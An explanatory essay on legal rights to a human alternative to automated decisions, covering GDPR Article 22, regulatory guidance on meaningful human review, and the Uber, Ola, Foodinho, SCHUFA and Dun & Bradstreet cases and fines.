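# Do rights to a human alternative constrain automated decision systems?

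## What a right to a human alternative promises

A right to a human alternative is a legal entitlement to have a human make or remake a decision that software would otherwise make alone. Legislators have written such rights into privacy law, consumer law and the rules for public agencies, mostly for decisions that can cause a person to lose money, work or freedom of movement. The phrase comes from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The last of its five principles, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", says that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and reach a person who can quickly fix problems. The Blueprint was not binding, but states such as California and Colorado have since adopted binding rules, and the European Union has had a rule on the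 subject since 1995.

The word "alternative" covers three different arrangements, which an invented case can illustrate. A woman applies to an online bank for a loan. The bank's software rejects her application within seconds because the address field is empty. She left it empty because the authorities keep her address secret after threats from a former partner. Her income and payment record are fine, and any employee who knew why the field was empty would have approved the loan.

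With an opt-out, she could have told the bank beforehand not to use the software on her, and an employee would have read her application from the start. But she would have had to know about the software, expect trouble from it and accept a slower answer before anything had gone wrong. With human review on request, she can ask an employee to look again after the refusal, and she can explain the blank field. By then she has a reason to act, but the refusal stands if she does not ask.

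Mandatory human review requires an employee to take part in every decision of a certain kind, whether or not anyone asks. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when a system's output takes effect only after a human approves it. The applicant doesn't need to know that the software exists to get this review. But she has no chance to make her case unless the employee decides to call her, and an employee with three hundred applications to clear by evening may rubber-stamp the output, approving it without judging the case independently.

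### Article 22, step by step

All three arrangements can be found, in some form, around Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 deals with automated decisions. A similar rule entered the EU's 1995 data protection directive at France's insistence, modelled on earlier French law (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*).

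The first paragraph of Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The automation and effect requirements each limit which decisions the right covers.

The word "solely" excludes the most cases from Article 22. If a bank employee really makes the decision and treats a computer's score as one factor, the article does not apply. But a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is not *meaningful*, for example if someone only presses "confirm". European regulators' 2018 guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 judgment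 on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to a summary in a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, a score that largely determines the outcome is itself an automated decision, even where a human makes the final one.

The effects must also be serious enough. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as the loss of a contract or a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" is a looser term, but the preamble to the Regulation gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The case of the woman with the secret address clearly meets this threshold.

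The second paragraph makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the third paragraph, an organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which need not be those three. The fourth paragraph narrows the exceptions for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

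The bank would probably rely on Article 22's contract exception, which would entitle the applicant to human review on request. The bank could also put an employee with real power over every application, which would look much like mandatory human review. The decision would then fall outside Article 22. The applicant would keep her general rights to see and correct her data, but the article would not entitle her to a second human review, even if the employee made the same mistake as the software.

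### A ban, or a right that someone must invoke

Lawyers have argued for years over what effect the first paragraph has when nobody complains. It is worded as a right, which people normally have to exercise, but most scholars have read it as a prohibition.

Thouvenin and colleagues explain how the bank's obligations depend on whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that applicants must invoke. If it is a ban, the bank may not use the software at all unless one of the three exceptions applies, and a regulator can fine the bank even if the automation harmed no applicant. If it is a right to invoke, the bank may use the software as long as it can decide without it whenever an applicant demands this and no exception applies. The law is then an opt-out, and the bank breaks it only by refusing such a demand.

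One argument for reading the article as a ban comes from its drafting history. The European Parliament's draft contained a right to "object" to profiling, which a person would have had to exercise, but the word is not in the final text. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts also treated the article as a ban, though they did not explain why. Thouvenin and colleagues concluded that it is not a ban, based on the article's purpose and its fit with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Their argument has since lost most of its practical force, because the Court of Justice has spoken of a prohibition in principle and the bank must now find an exception.

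In November 2025, the European Commission reopened the matter in its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, read the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The board of national privacy regulators (EDPB) and the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions (EDPS) asked for clearer wording (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the two bodies wanted to keep the prohibition as the court had described it.

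Member states have moved in that direction, with one concession to business. Their first compromise text dropped the Commission's change altogether, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second, in April 2026, brought an amendment back. An explanatory note to that text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes it as keeping "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But a new recital would make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have taken the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

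For the loan applicant, the April recital may matter more than the old debate about bans and rights. Under a strict reading of necessity, hardly any bank could use the contract exception, because employees can approve loans. Under a looser reading, most banks could use it, and in practice she would get a review if she asked for one.

### What the rights are for

The most obvious purpose of a right to a human alternative is to correct errors. Software works from the fields its designers chose, and some mistakes happen because relevant facts fall outside those fields. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives everyday examples: a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, a system flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment, and an address field is empty because the address is secret. A person who learns the facts would quickly understand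 what happened in each case.

People also want a hearing for its own sake. Someone who explains herself to a person with the power to change the outcome receives a kind of respect that an online form does not provide, even if the answer is still no. The right can also act as a deterrent, because a bank that expects to defend its refusals one by one has a reason to test its software before using it.

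"A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, considers four possible grounds for a general right and concludes that none of them supports it. The grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state reason about each case separately, and harm to third parties. Humans make errors too, often more than machines do, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons. Huq would prefer to give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the statistical sense, a credit model is well calibrated if about one in ten of the people it rates at a 10% risk of default do default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover discrimination and privacy as well.

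In "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that individuals should have a right to challenge automated decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They are responding to US proposals that rely almost entirely on audits and advance rules for whole systems, and they want the right to supplement those measures. Much of the article discusses how far the law should spell out the procedure for a challenge, and whether it should also fix the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. Article 22 includes a right to "contest" a decision but does not describe a hearing or set a test for when a decision must be overturned.

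The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Huq's argument is strongest against opt-outs and mandatory human review, where a human may judge the same file as the software and judge it worse. An applicant who contests a refusal, however, brings new information. Calibration is a property of groups, so a model can be well calibrated over a million applicants and still refuse the woman with the secret address. Huq has the better argument about people who never complain, because an individual right does little for them directly, whereas a repair to the system reaches everyone.

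### When human involvement is meaningful

A reviewer who cannot or will not disagree with the machine's output serves none of these purposes. Meaningful human involvement needs someone with the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. In 2025, two European regulators tried to turn that idea into something an organisation could check.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its consultation document in March. It mainly covers the human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22, though the Authority considers the same points relevant to a review on request. Most of the document is questions for organisations to ask themselves, grouped under four headings. The Authority warns against using them as a checklist.

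Under "human", the main question is whether reviewers can consider things the algorithm did not. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers should also know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, and the Authority asks whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. The Authority suggests using a team in specialised fields such as medicine, where one person may not master both the subject and the software.

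"Technology and design" deals with how the interface influences the reviewer. A risk score shown in red suggests guilt. A label such as "potential fraudster", if it comes first, affects how the reviewer interprets everything that follows. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong, underlies both effects. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the system's output, and then compare the two.

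The questions on "process" cover how much time reviewers have and whether they have the power to overrule the algorithm. The Authority does not set a minimum number of minutes per case, since this depends on the decision, but it is wary of daily targets. It also distinguishes formal permission to overrule the algorithm from the ability to do so in practice. Staff at Polish employment offices had permission but rarely used it, because they had learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change and they feared punishment.

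"Governance" covers written policy, training and monitoring. The simplest measure to monitor is the override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer who sees every case departs from the system's output. The Authority rightly recommends it only as a starting point, since a rate near zero could come from an excellent algorithm or from a reviewer who has stopped reading. A better test is what the Authority calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation inserts deliberately wrong outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. After the consultation, the Authority developed guidelines on the subject, which the Dutch government announced in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

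The European Data Protection Supervisor took a wider view in September, in the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight that offers no legal interpretation. It distinguishes two words that people often use as synonyms. Oversight is "meaningful" if the human takes an active part that improves decisions, as opposed to going through a formality. It is "effective" if outcomes actually get better, for instance because the human prevents harm. From work by Sterz and colleagues (2024) the EDPS takes four necessary conditions for effectiveness:

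- the system has a means of intervening and overriding;
- the operator has the information needed to judge the output;
- the operator has agency, that is, real freedom to overrule;
- the operator has "fitting intentions", and so is actually trying to protect the people affected.

The condition about intentions is the unusual one. The EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop a wrong one. But management's targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper check, a problem that more training would not have done much to fix.

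The EDPS also proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system runs on its own and organise oversight to match. Many products sold as "decision support" would fit that description.

The EDPS repeats an old objection to all such tests. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a human to check the machine. The monitor, Bainbridge wrote, "has been given an impossible task". This problem is serious for anyone who must verify a calculation over thousands of data points, case after case, but less so for an employee who has just heard from an applicant why a field is blank. The tests may well be easier to meet in reviews on request than in mandatory review, because the person who asks tends to supply the missing fact.

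### From a wrong refusal to a corrected one

Even a good reviewer can correct errors only in the cases they receive. When review happens only on request, the law must cover the decision, and someone must tell the affected person that software made it and that a review is available. The person must then ask for a review, and the reviewer must notice the error and reverse it.

Any of these can fail without anybody breaking the law. A decision can fall outside Article 22 because an employee had a real part in it. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decisions covered by Article 22 and to give meaningful information about the logic behind them, but the disclosure may sit in a privacy notice that few applicants open. Those who read it may think a review is hopeless, or may already have borrowed elsewhere.

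The table follows 10,000 wrong refusals through the chain. All the percentages are invented.

| Condition | Invented share | Wrong refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10,000 |
| The law covers the decision | 80% | 8,000 |
| Someone tells the person | 70% | 5,600 |
| The person asks for a review | 5% | 280 |
| The reviewer reverses the error | 50% | 140 |

Under the right, the bank corrects 140 errors, or 1.4%. Because the shares multiply, the smallest one, the share of informed people who ask for a review, has the most room for improvement. Perfect reviewers would double the corrections to 280, and full coverage and full notice together would raise them to 250. If everyone who knew about the review asked for one, the bank would correct 2,800 errors with the same quality of review.

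Mandatory human review doesn't depend on people being told they can have a review or asking for one. If it applied to the same 8,000 covered cases, a reviewer who caught one error in fifty would correct 160, slightly more than the whole process of notice, request and review. That is a low catch rate, but a reviewer who approved nearly every automated decision could still fall short of it. The comparison also leaves out the bank's cost of paying people to read every correct refusal, and the correct decisions that some reviewers would change to wrong ones.

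The take-up rate is the share of people entitled to an opt-out or a review who use it, and the reversal rate is the share of requested reviews or appeals that change the decision. Real figures are harder to interpret than invented ones because both rates normally combine people the system treated wrongly with people it treated correctly, and nobody knows in advance which is which. A reversal rate of 50% does not mean that half of all refusals were wrong. People with the strongest grounds may be the most likely to ask for a review, in which case errors are less common among people who don't ask than the rate suggests. Or the people who ask may just be those with time, confidence and a good command of the language, in which case the rate is weak evidence about everyone else.

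The 140 also leaves out errors that never happen because the right exists, and the right can prevent errors even when few people make requests. One reversal can expose a fault that affects thousands. If the bank learns from a single complaint that its software treats every blank address as a reason to refuse, it can change the rule for all later applicants. This is partly why the Dutch Data Protection Authority wants organisations to count requests for human intervention and follow them up. If Article 22 is read as a prohibition, a regulator can also fine the bank when nobody has requested human intervention.

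But a bank can reduce reversals either by improving the software or by moving the review form deeper into its menus. If a reversal takes only half an hour of an employee's time, 140 of them a year are no reason to rebuild the software. The bank has more reason to do so if a regulator treats those 140 as evidence about the other 9,860.

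## Uber drivers removed by software

Uber removes drivers by deactivating the accounts through which they receive trips. The company runs its European business from Amsterdam, so complaints from London, Lisbon and France have gone to Dutch judges or the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Uber's main defence has been that its employees decided to remove drivers, which would put those decisions outside Article 22, so the courts had to establish what the employees actually did.

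### From flag to deactivation

Uber used software to detect signs of fraud and low passenger ratings. Sterling's Reuters report of August 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions needless detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete them. In one case that reached the Amsterdam courts, an automated rule used the number of rides a driver had completed, the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a cancellation fee, and the ratio between the two. It flagged him because he had collected the fee unusually often in a short time. That pattern may indicate fraud, but a driver could also produce it by waiting outside a station where passengers often cancel.

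A fraud flag could lead to a temporary block, but Uber said people intervened before a permanent removal. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the later appeal, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an "operational risk team" then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's output for facts that would confirm fraud or rule it out. The two had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling on the process. Human review was therefore mandatory under the process Uber described, and fairly strict.

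The Dutch data protection regulator found that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for low ratings without human review. The software did this temporarily at first, then permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber disputes the finding about permanent deactivation.

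Of the four drivers whose case went to appeal, three received notices that accused them of fraud without giving details, according to BDK Advokati. The fourth driver's notice described the alleged conduct. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate them. Its privacy notice did disclose, in general terms, that it used automated decision-making to deactivate fraudulent users. From these texts alone, the first three drivers would not have known what to rebut, and none of the four would have known that anyone at Uber might listen.

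### Opposite results from one court

In early 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled twice on Uber deactivations, about two weeks apart, and reached opposite results. The judgment of 24 February, which became public in April, is a much weaker precedent than the other because it was a default judgment. Uber did not appear, so the court granted the claim without hearing a defence.

The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) had brought that case. The court held that the deactivations were solely automated decisions. It annulled them, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reported that the court ordered Uber to pay just under €99,000 in compensation and to reinstate six drivers within a week or pay €5,000 a day, up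 to €50,000. Uber said it had only just heard of the case because the union had not followed the proper procedure. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered both the summons and the judgment to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Uber then applied to have the judgment set aside, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint.

One of the six was Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver. The app had detected two attempts to sign in to his account from different places, and Uber accused him of sharing it. A month later Transport for London, the city's transport authority, revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either. In April 2021 a magistrates' court ordered the authority to give the licence back. It concluded that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised the authority's willingness to accept Uber's evidence. Transport for London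 told Computer Weekly that it always asks for the evidence behind an operator's dismissal and reviews it. If the magistrates were right, a public body with the power to reach a different result had accepted Uber's accusation without checking it.

Uber did appear in the other case, which the court decided on 11 March. Four drivers argued that software had deactivated them, and Uber responded by describing its two-person risk team. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers did not contest Uber's description. The court therefore concluded that the decisions were not solely automated and that Uber did not have to explain its algorithm. Two of the four drivers still won access to the personal data behind their removal, because Uber had never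 specified what they had done.

Uber also won a companion judgment on how it matches drivers with passengers, because the drivers had not shown that the matching affected them significantly. Uber told the press that the court had confirmed its "meaningful human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. This overstated the ruling, because the court had accepted an unchallenged description of the review without examining how the reviewers worked. Even so, Gellert and colleagues called the human involvement clear-cut because a whole team took the decisions.

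Drivers did better against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Ola's software deducted money from a driver's earnings when it classified a ride as invalid. The court found that these deductions were automated and significant enough to fall under Article 22, and it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for them and the role those criteria played. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation.

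### What the appeal court looked for

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments, two on Uber and one on Ola. In the deactivation case, it reversed the lower court's ruling on human review. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Jacob Turner, a barrister at Fountain Court who advised the drivers' lawyer.

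The court relied mostly on what Uber failed to show. Uber maintained that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal, but it did not explain how the employees' work had influenced the outcome. Nothing indicated that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the evidence also included no examples or figures for drivers whose future the team had decided on the basis of a conversation after a temporary block.

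The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which he did not dispute, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really taken part. This test is generous because, although the interview gave him a chance the other three did not have to supply a missing fact, it does not show that the interviewer was free to overrule the software or gave his answers any weight.

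Uber described much the same two-person process to both courts. The description was enough in 2021, but in 2023 Uber had to show that the process made a difference. The missing figures would have shown roughly how often reviewers overrode the software. If reviewers had regularly rejected fraud flags, a count of those rejections would have been strong evidence in Uber's favour.

The three successful drivers won access to information. Besides Article 22, they relied on the GDPR's right of access, which covers the logic behind an automated decision. The court wanted the companies to disclose which factors the software had considered and how it weighted them at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court answered that a company may withhold some information, but that withholding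 all of it was disproportionate.

The court held that a company must explain how its algorithm worked only if the decision was solely automated. Once a human takes a real part, the driver loses the right to this explanation, even if the algorithm's score was the main reason for the decision. The interviewed driver therefore got no explanation of the software. Metikoš (2023) criticises this effect of the rulings in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, and prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a partly automated decision.

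In a statement that TaxiPoint reproduced, Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It then failed to hand over what the court had ordered. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber owed two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalty payments for 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day. The court refused to cap the penalty.

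*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* is an account of that ruling by ADCU, the drivers' union. Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic, but nothing useful about the profiling or the factors behind the decision. It again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge thought it possible that Uber was deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model". Two and a half years after the first ruling, the drivers still did not know why the software had flagged them.

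### The fine of August 2026

The French drivers took a slower route, through regulators. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of a group that grew to 171 Uber drivers. The CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, which leads on cases involving companies with European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million for informing drivers poorly and €290 million for sending their data to the United States.

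On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a third fine against Uber, of €824,990,000, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", which is harsher wording than the appeal court's in 2023. The judges had found that people were involved but did little of substance.

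The two findings cover different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The appeal court considered permanent removals for fraud, for which Uber had a risk team. The regulator considered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

| Reason | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Regulator: no human took part. Uber: usually brief. | Uber: people reviewed every case. Court of Appeal: review of three drivers little more than symbolic. |
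| Low ratings | Regulator: no human took part. | Regulator: sometimes no human took part. Uber: never automated. |

The regulator's view of temporary suspensions may have the widest consequences. A driver earns nothing through Uber during a block, and a reviewer who lifts it on the fourth day does not restore the earnings lost in the first three. Uber can argue that it needs to stop suspected fraud at once, as a bank does when it freezes a card. But the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Even a good human review on request would not meet that demand, because it happens after the driver is blocked.

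Uber rejected almost all of this. It told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and the "disproportionate fine", and that its policies included human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had not permanently deactivated such accounts without human review. On ratings, it contradicted the regulator, saying it had never automated decisions to remove a driver permanently. It also said that few people were affected, with 126 drivers in Europe losing their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reported that Uber told the Associated Press in a written statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber has appealed, and no court has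 yet ruled on the fine.

DutchNews and Reuters report Uber's central denial slightly differently. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber "no longer" removed drivers permanently by software alone, which would amount to admitting that it once did. Reuters, which had the statement first-hand, reports "never". The appeal will probably depend partly on what "automated" covers. Uber also told the judges in 2023 that people had made the decisions, but the court still treated three of them as solely automated.

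The figure of 126 is more useful, but it covers only 2021 and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended temporarily. Uber disputes the temporary suspensions less than any other part of the finding. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations* reports that about 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe at the time of the infringements behind that earlier fine. If the number was similar in 2021, about one driver in a thousand lost an account over ratings that year. The authority has not published its own count.

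The authority also did not base the fine on the number of people harmed. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that this fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, which was about €44.5 billion. According to the same article, the European Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would have made the contract exception easier for Uber to use.

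### Couriers in Italy and a new EU directive

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in the summer of 2021, five years before the Dutch fine. The platform automatically excluded couriers from job opportunities when their ratings fell below a certain level. The Garante found this discriminatory and in breach of the GDPR because couriers could neither get a human review nor challenge the result. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues summarise this finding in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, but they name Deliveroo while citing the order against Foodinho. The Garante separately fined Deliveroo €2.5 million within weeks of the Foodinho fine, largely because the company had told its couriers too little about the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts.

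A Foodinho courier could keep an account but lose access to work, which can amount to dismissal without any message saying so. The Garante objected that Foodinho lacked the safeguards required by Article 22(3), which a platform can add by offering human review on request while the software keeps running. The Dutch authority instead applied the prohibition in Article 22(1), which requires a human to be involved before an account is deactivated. The Italian approach is easier for platforms but leaves more to couriers, who have to notice a decline in job offers and suspect that a score caused it. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million and again found that couriers had no way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions.

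The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 (Directive 2024/2831) gives people who work through apps more specific rights than Article 22 does. Under the Commission's December 2021 draft, as Clifford and colleagues describe it, platforms would have had to explain significant decisions, review them on request, and employ enough people to monitor the effects of their systems. Unions and other representatives would have been able to enforce these rights for workers. The adopted text goes further on removals by requiring a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

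This covers the temporary suspensions in the Dutch case, whether or not a regulator considers a few days without income "significant". The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The right to an explanation extends to decisions that software merely supported. This closes the gap that Metikoš identified, because a driver in the EU can have both human involvement and an explanation.

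The directive also partly addresses the Kraków problem. The people who oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. But the directive sets no minimum time per case and does not require platforms to publish how often reviewers disagree with the software. An inspector who checks only that a platform has reviewers could still approve a team of two employees who confirm every flag. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is no record yet of how inspectors will treat such a team. The London drivers who brought most of the Amsterdam cases will not benefit, because the directive applies to work done in the EU.

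### What changed for drivers, and why

The Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the violations. The fine cannot have stopped them, because the authority examined incidents up to 2022 and did not impose the fine until August 2026. The appeal ruling of April 2023 also came after the last of those incidents. Uber says it dropped the policies "years ago", which is consistent with this timing, but it gives no date or reason.

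By the end of 2022 Uber had faced the French complaint, the union's lawsuits, the default judgment and a draft directive aimed at its line of business. The timing suggests that some of this pressure worked. A GDPR complaint also creates the threat of a very large fine long before a regulator imposes one, so the threat may have mattered even though the fine in this case came late. But the contested ruling of March 2021 had held that Uber's fraud reviews were lawful, and a company can have commercial reasons to stop removing drivers by software. The legal pressure probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

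Article 22 did little for drivers acting alone. Uber had told the four drivers in the appeal case that its decision was final, so they could not get human review by asking for it. They made progress because a union could pay for years of litigation, and the French complainants did because an organisation collected their cases. A prohibition also helped the French drivers more than an opt-out would have, because the regulator could act on the whole practice.

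The individual results were modest. Six drivers obtained a reinstatement order that Uber sought to overturn. Three won a right to information, and two of them had to go back to court to enforce it. The French complainants receive nothing from the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose group PersonalData.io helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation.

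According to Uber, drivers who face deactivation should now get a human review and a chance to appeal. It is unclear whether that review is better than the one in Kraków. Uber did not say in its replies to the fine how often its reviewers reject a flag or how many appeals succeed, which is roughly the evidence it lacked in 2023.

The legal dispute has meanwhile moved on to decisions that Uber's software makes far more often. The Dutch foundation WIE International argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its summons, that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate trips. It wants compensation for drivers in seven countries, and it is asking the court to make Uber stop the automated decisions and destroy the driver data behind them. In a preliminary estimate, its economic consultants, Oxera, found that 48% of the drivers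 in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures. If the foundation wins, Uber could not easily comply by hiring reviewers, because an employee can study a fraud file before closing an account but could hardly review the price of each trip in the seconds before a driver accepts it.

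## Credit scoring in Europe and the wider record of fines

Uber ran the software, employed the reviewers and closed the accounts, so its drivers knew which company to sue. In consumer credit, a credit agency usually calculates a score and a bank or phone company relies on it to refuse a contract, so each can tell the applicant that the other made the decision.

### One refusal, two firms

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Its scores estimate how likely people are to pay what they owe. The software assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has.

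In July 2018 a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA used a model built for EasyCredit to give her a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she thought were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection regulator sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ then sued the regulator in Wiesbaden, where the court referred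 the case to the Court of Justice.

They were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A human review at the bank would run into the same problem, since an employee can see a score of 85.96% but not any mistake behind it.

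### When a score counts as a decision

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It held that the effects were serious enough for Article 22 because the Wiesbaden judges had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. A score therefore falls under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

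A bank can no longer keep a credit score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal if the employee simply follows the score. SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits poorly because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not SCHUFA. That leaves explicit consent or a national law that authorises scoring. The Court of Justice held that such a law must contain at least the safeguards attached to the other two exceptions, including human intervention, although the wording of Article 22 leaves this open.

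The test oddly makes the legality of SCHUFA's scoring depend on what its customers do with the scores. A score can count as an automated decision when a lender rejects everyone below a cut-off, but as only one piece of information when the lender also studies income and collateral. Applicants can't see how a lender uses the score, and SCHUFA has limited control over it.

Human review at SCHUFA would also have limits. If the woman with the secret address had a low score because of the blank field, a SCHUFA employee could correct the score but not grant the loan. She would still have to persuade the bank to reconsider her application.

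### What the firm has to explain

In the next leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency, which had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", claimed trade secrecy in court and lost in October 2019.

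The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK had to sue again, and this time the court appointed an expert. The court also found clear signs that the agency had given her false information. The information she received showed a very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

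The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice set a less technical standard, holding that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the computation meets this standard, because they are not concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

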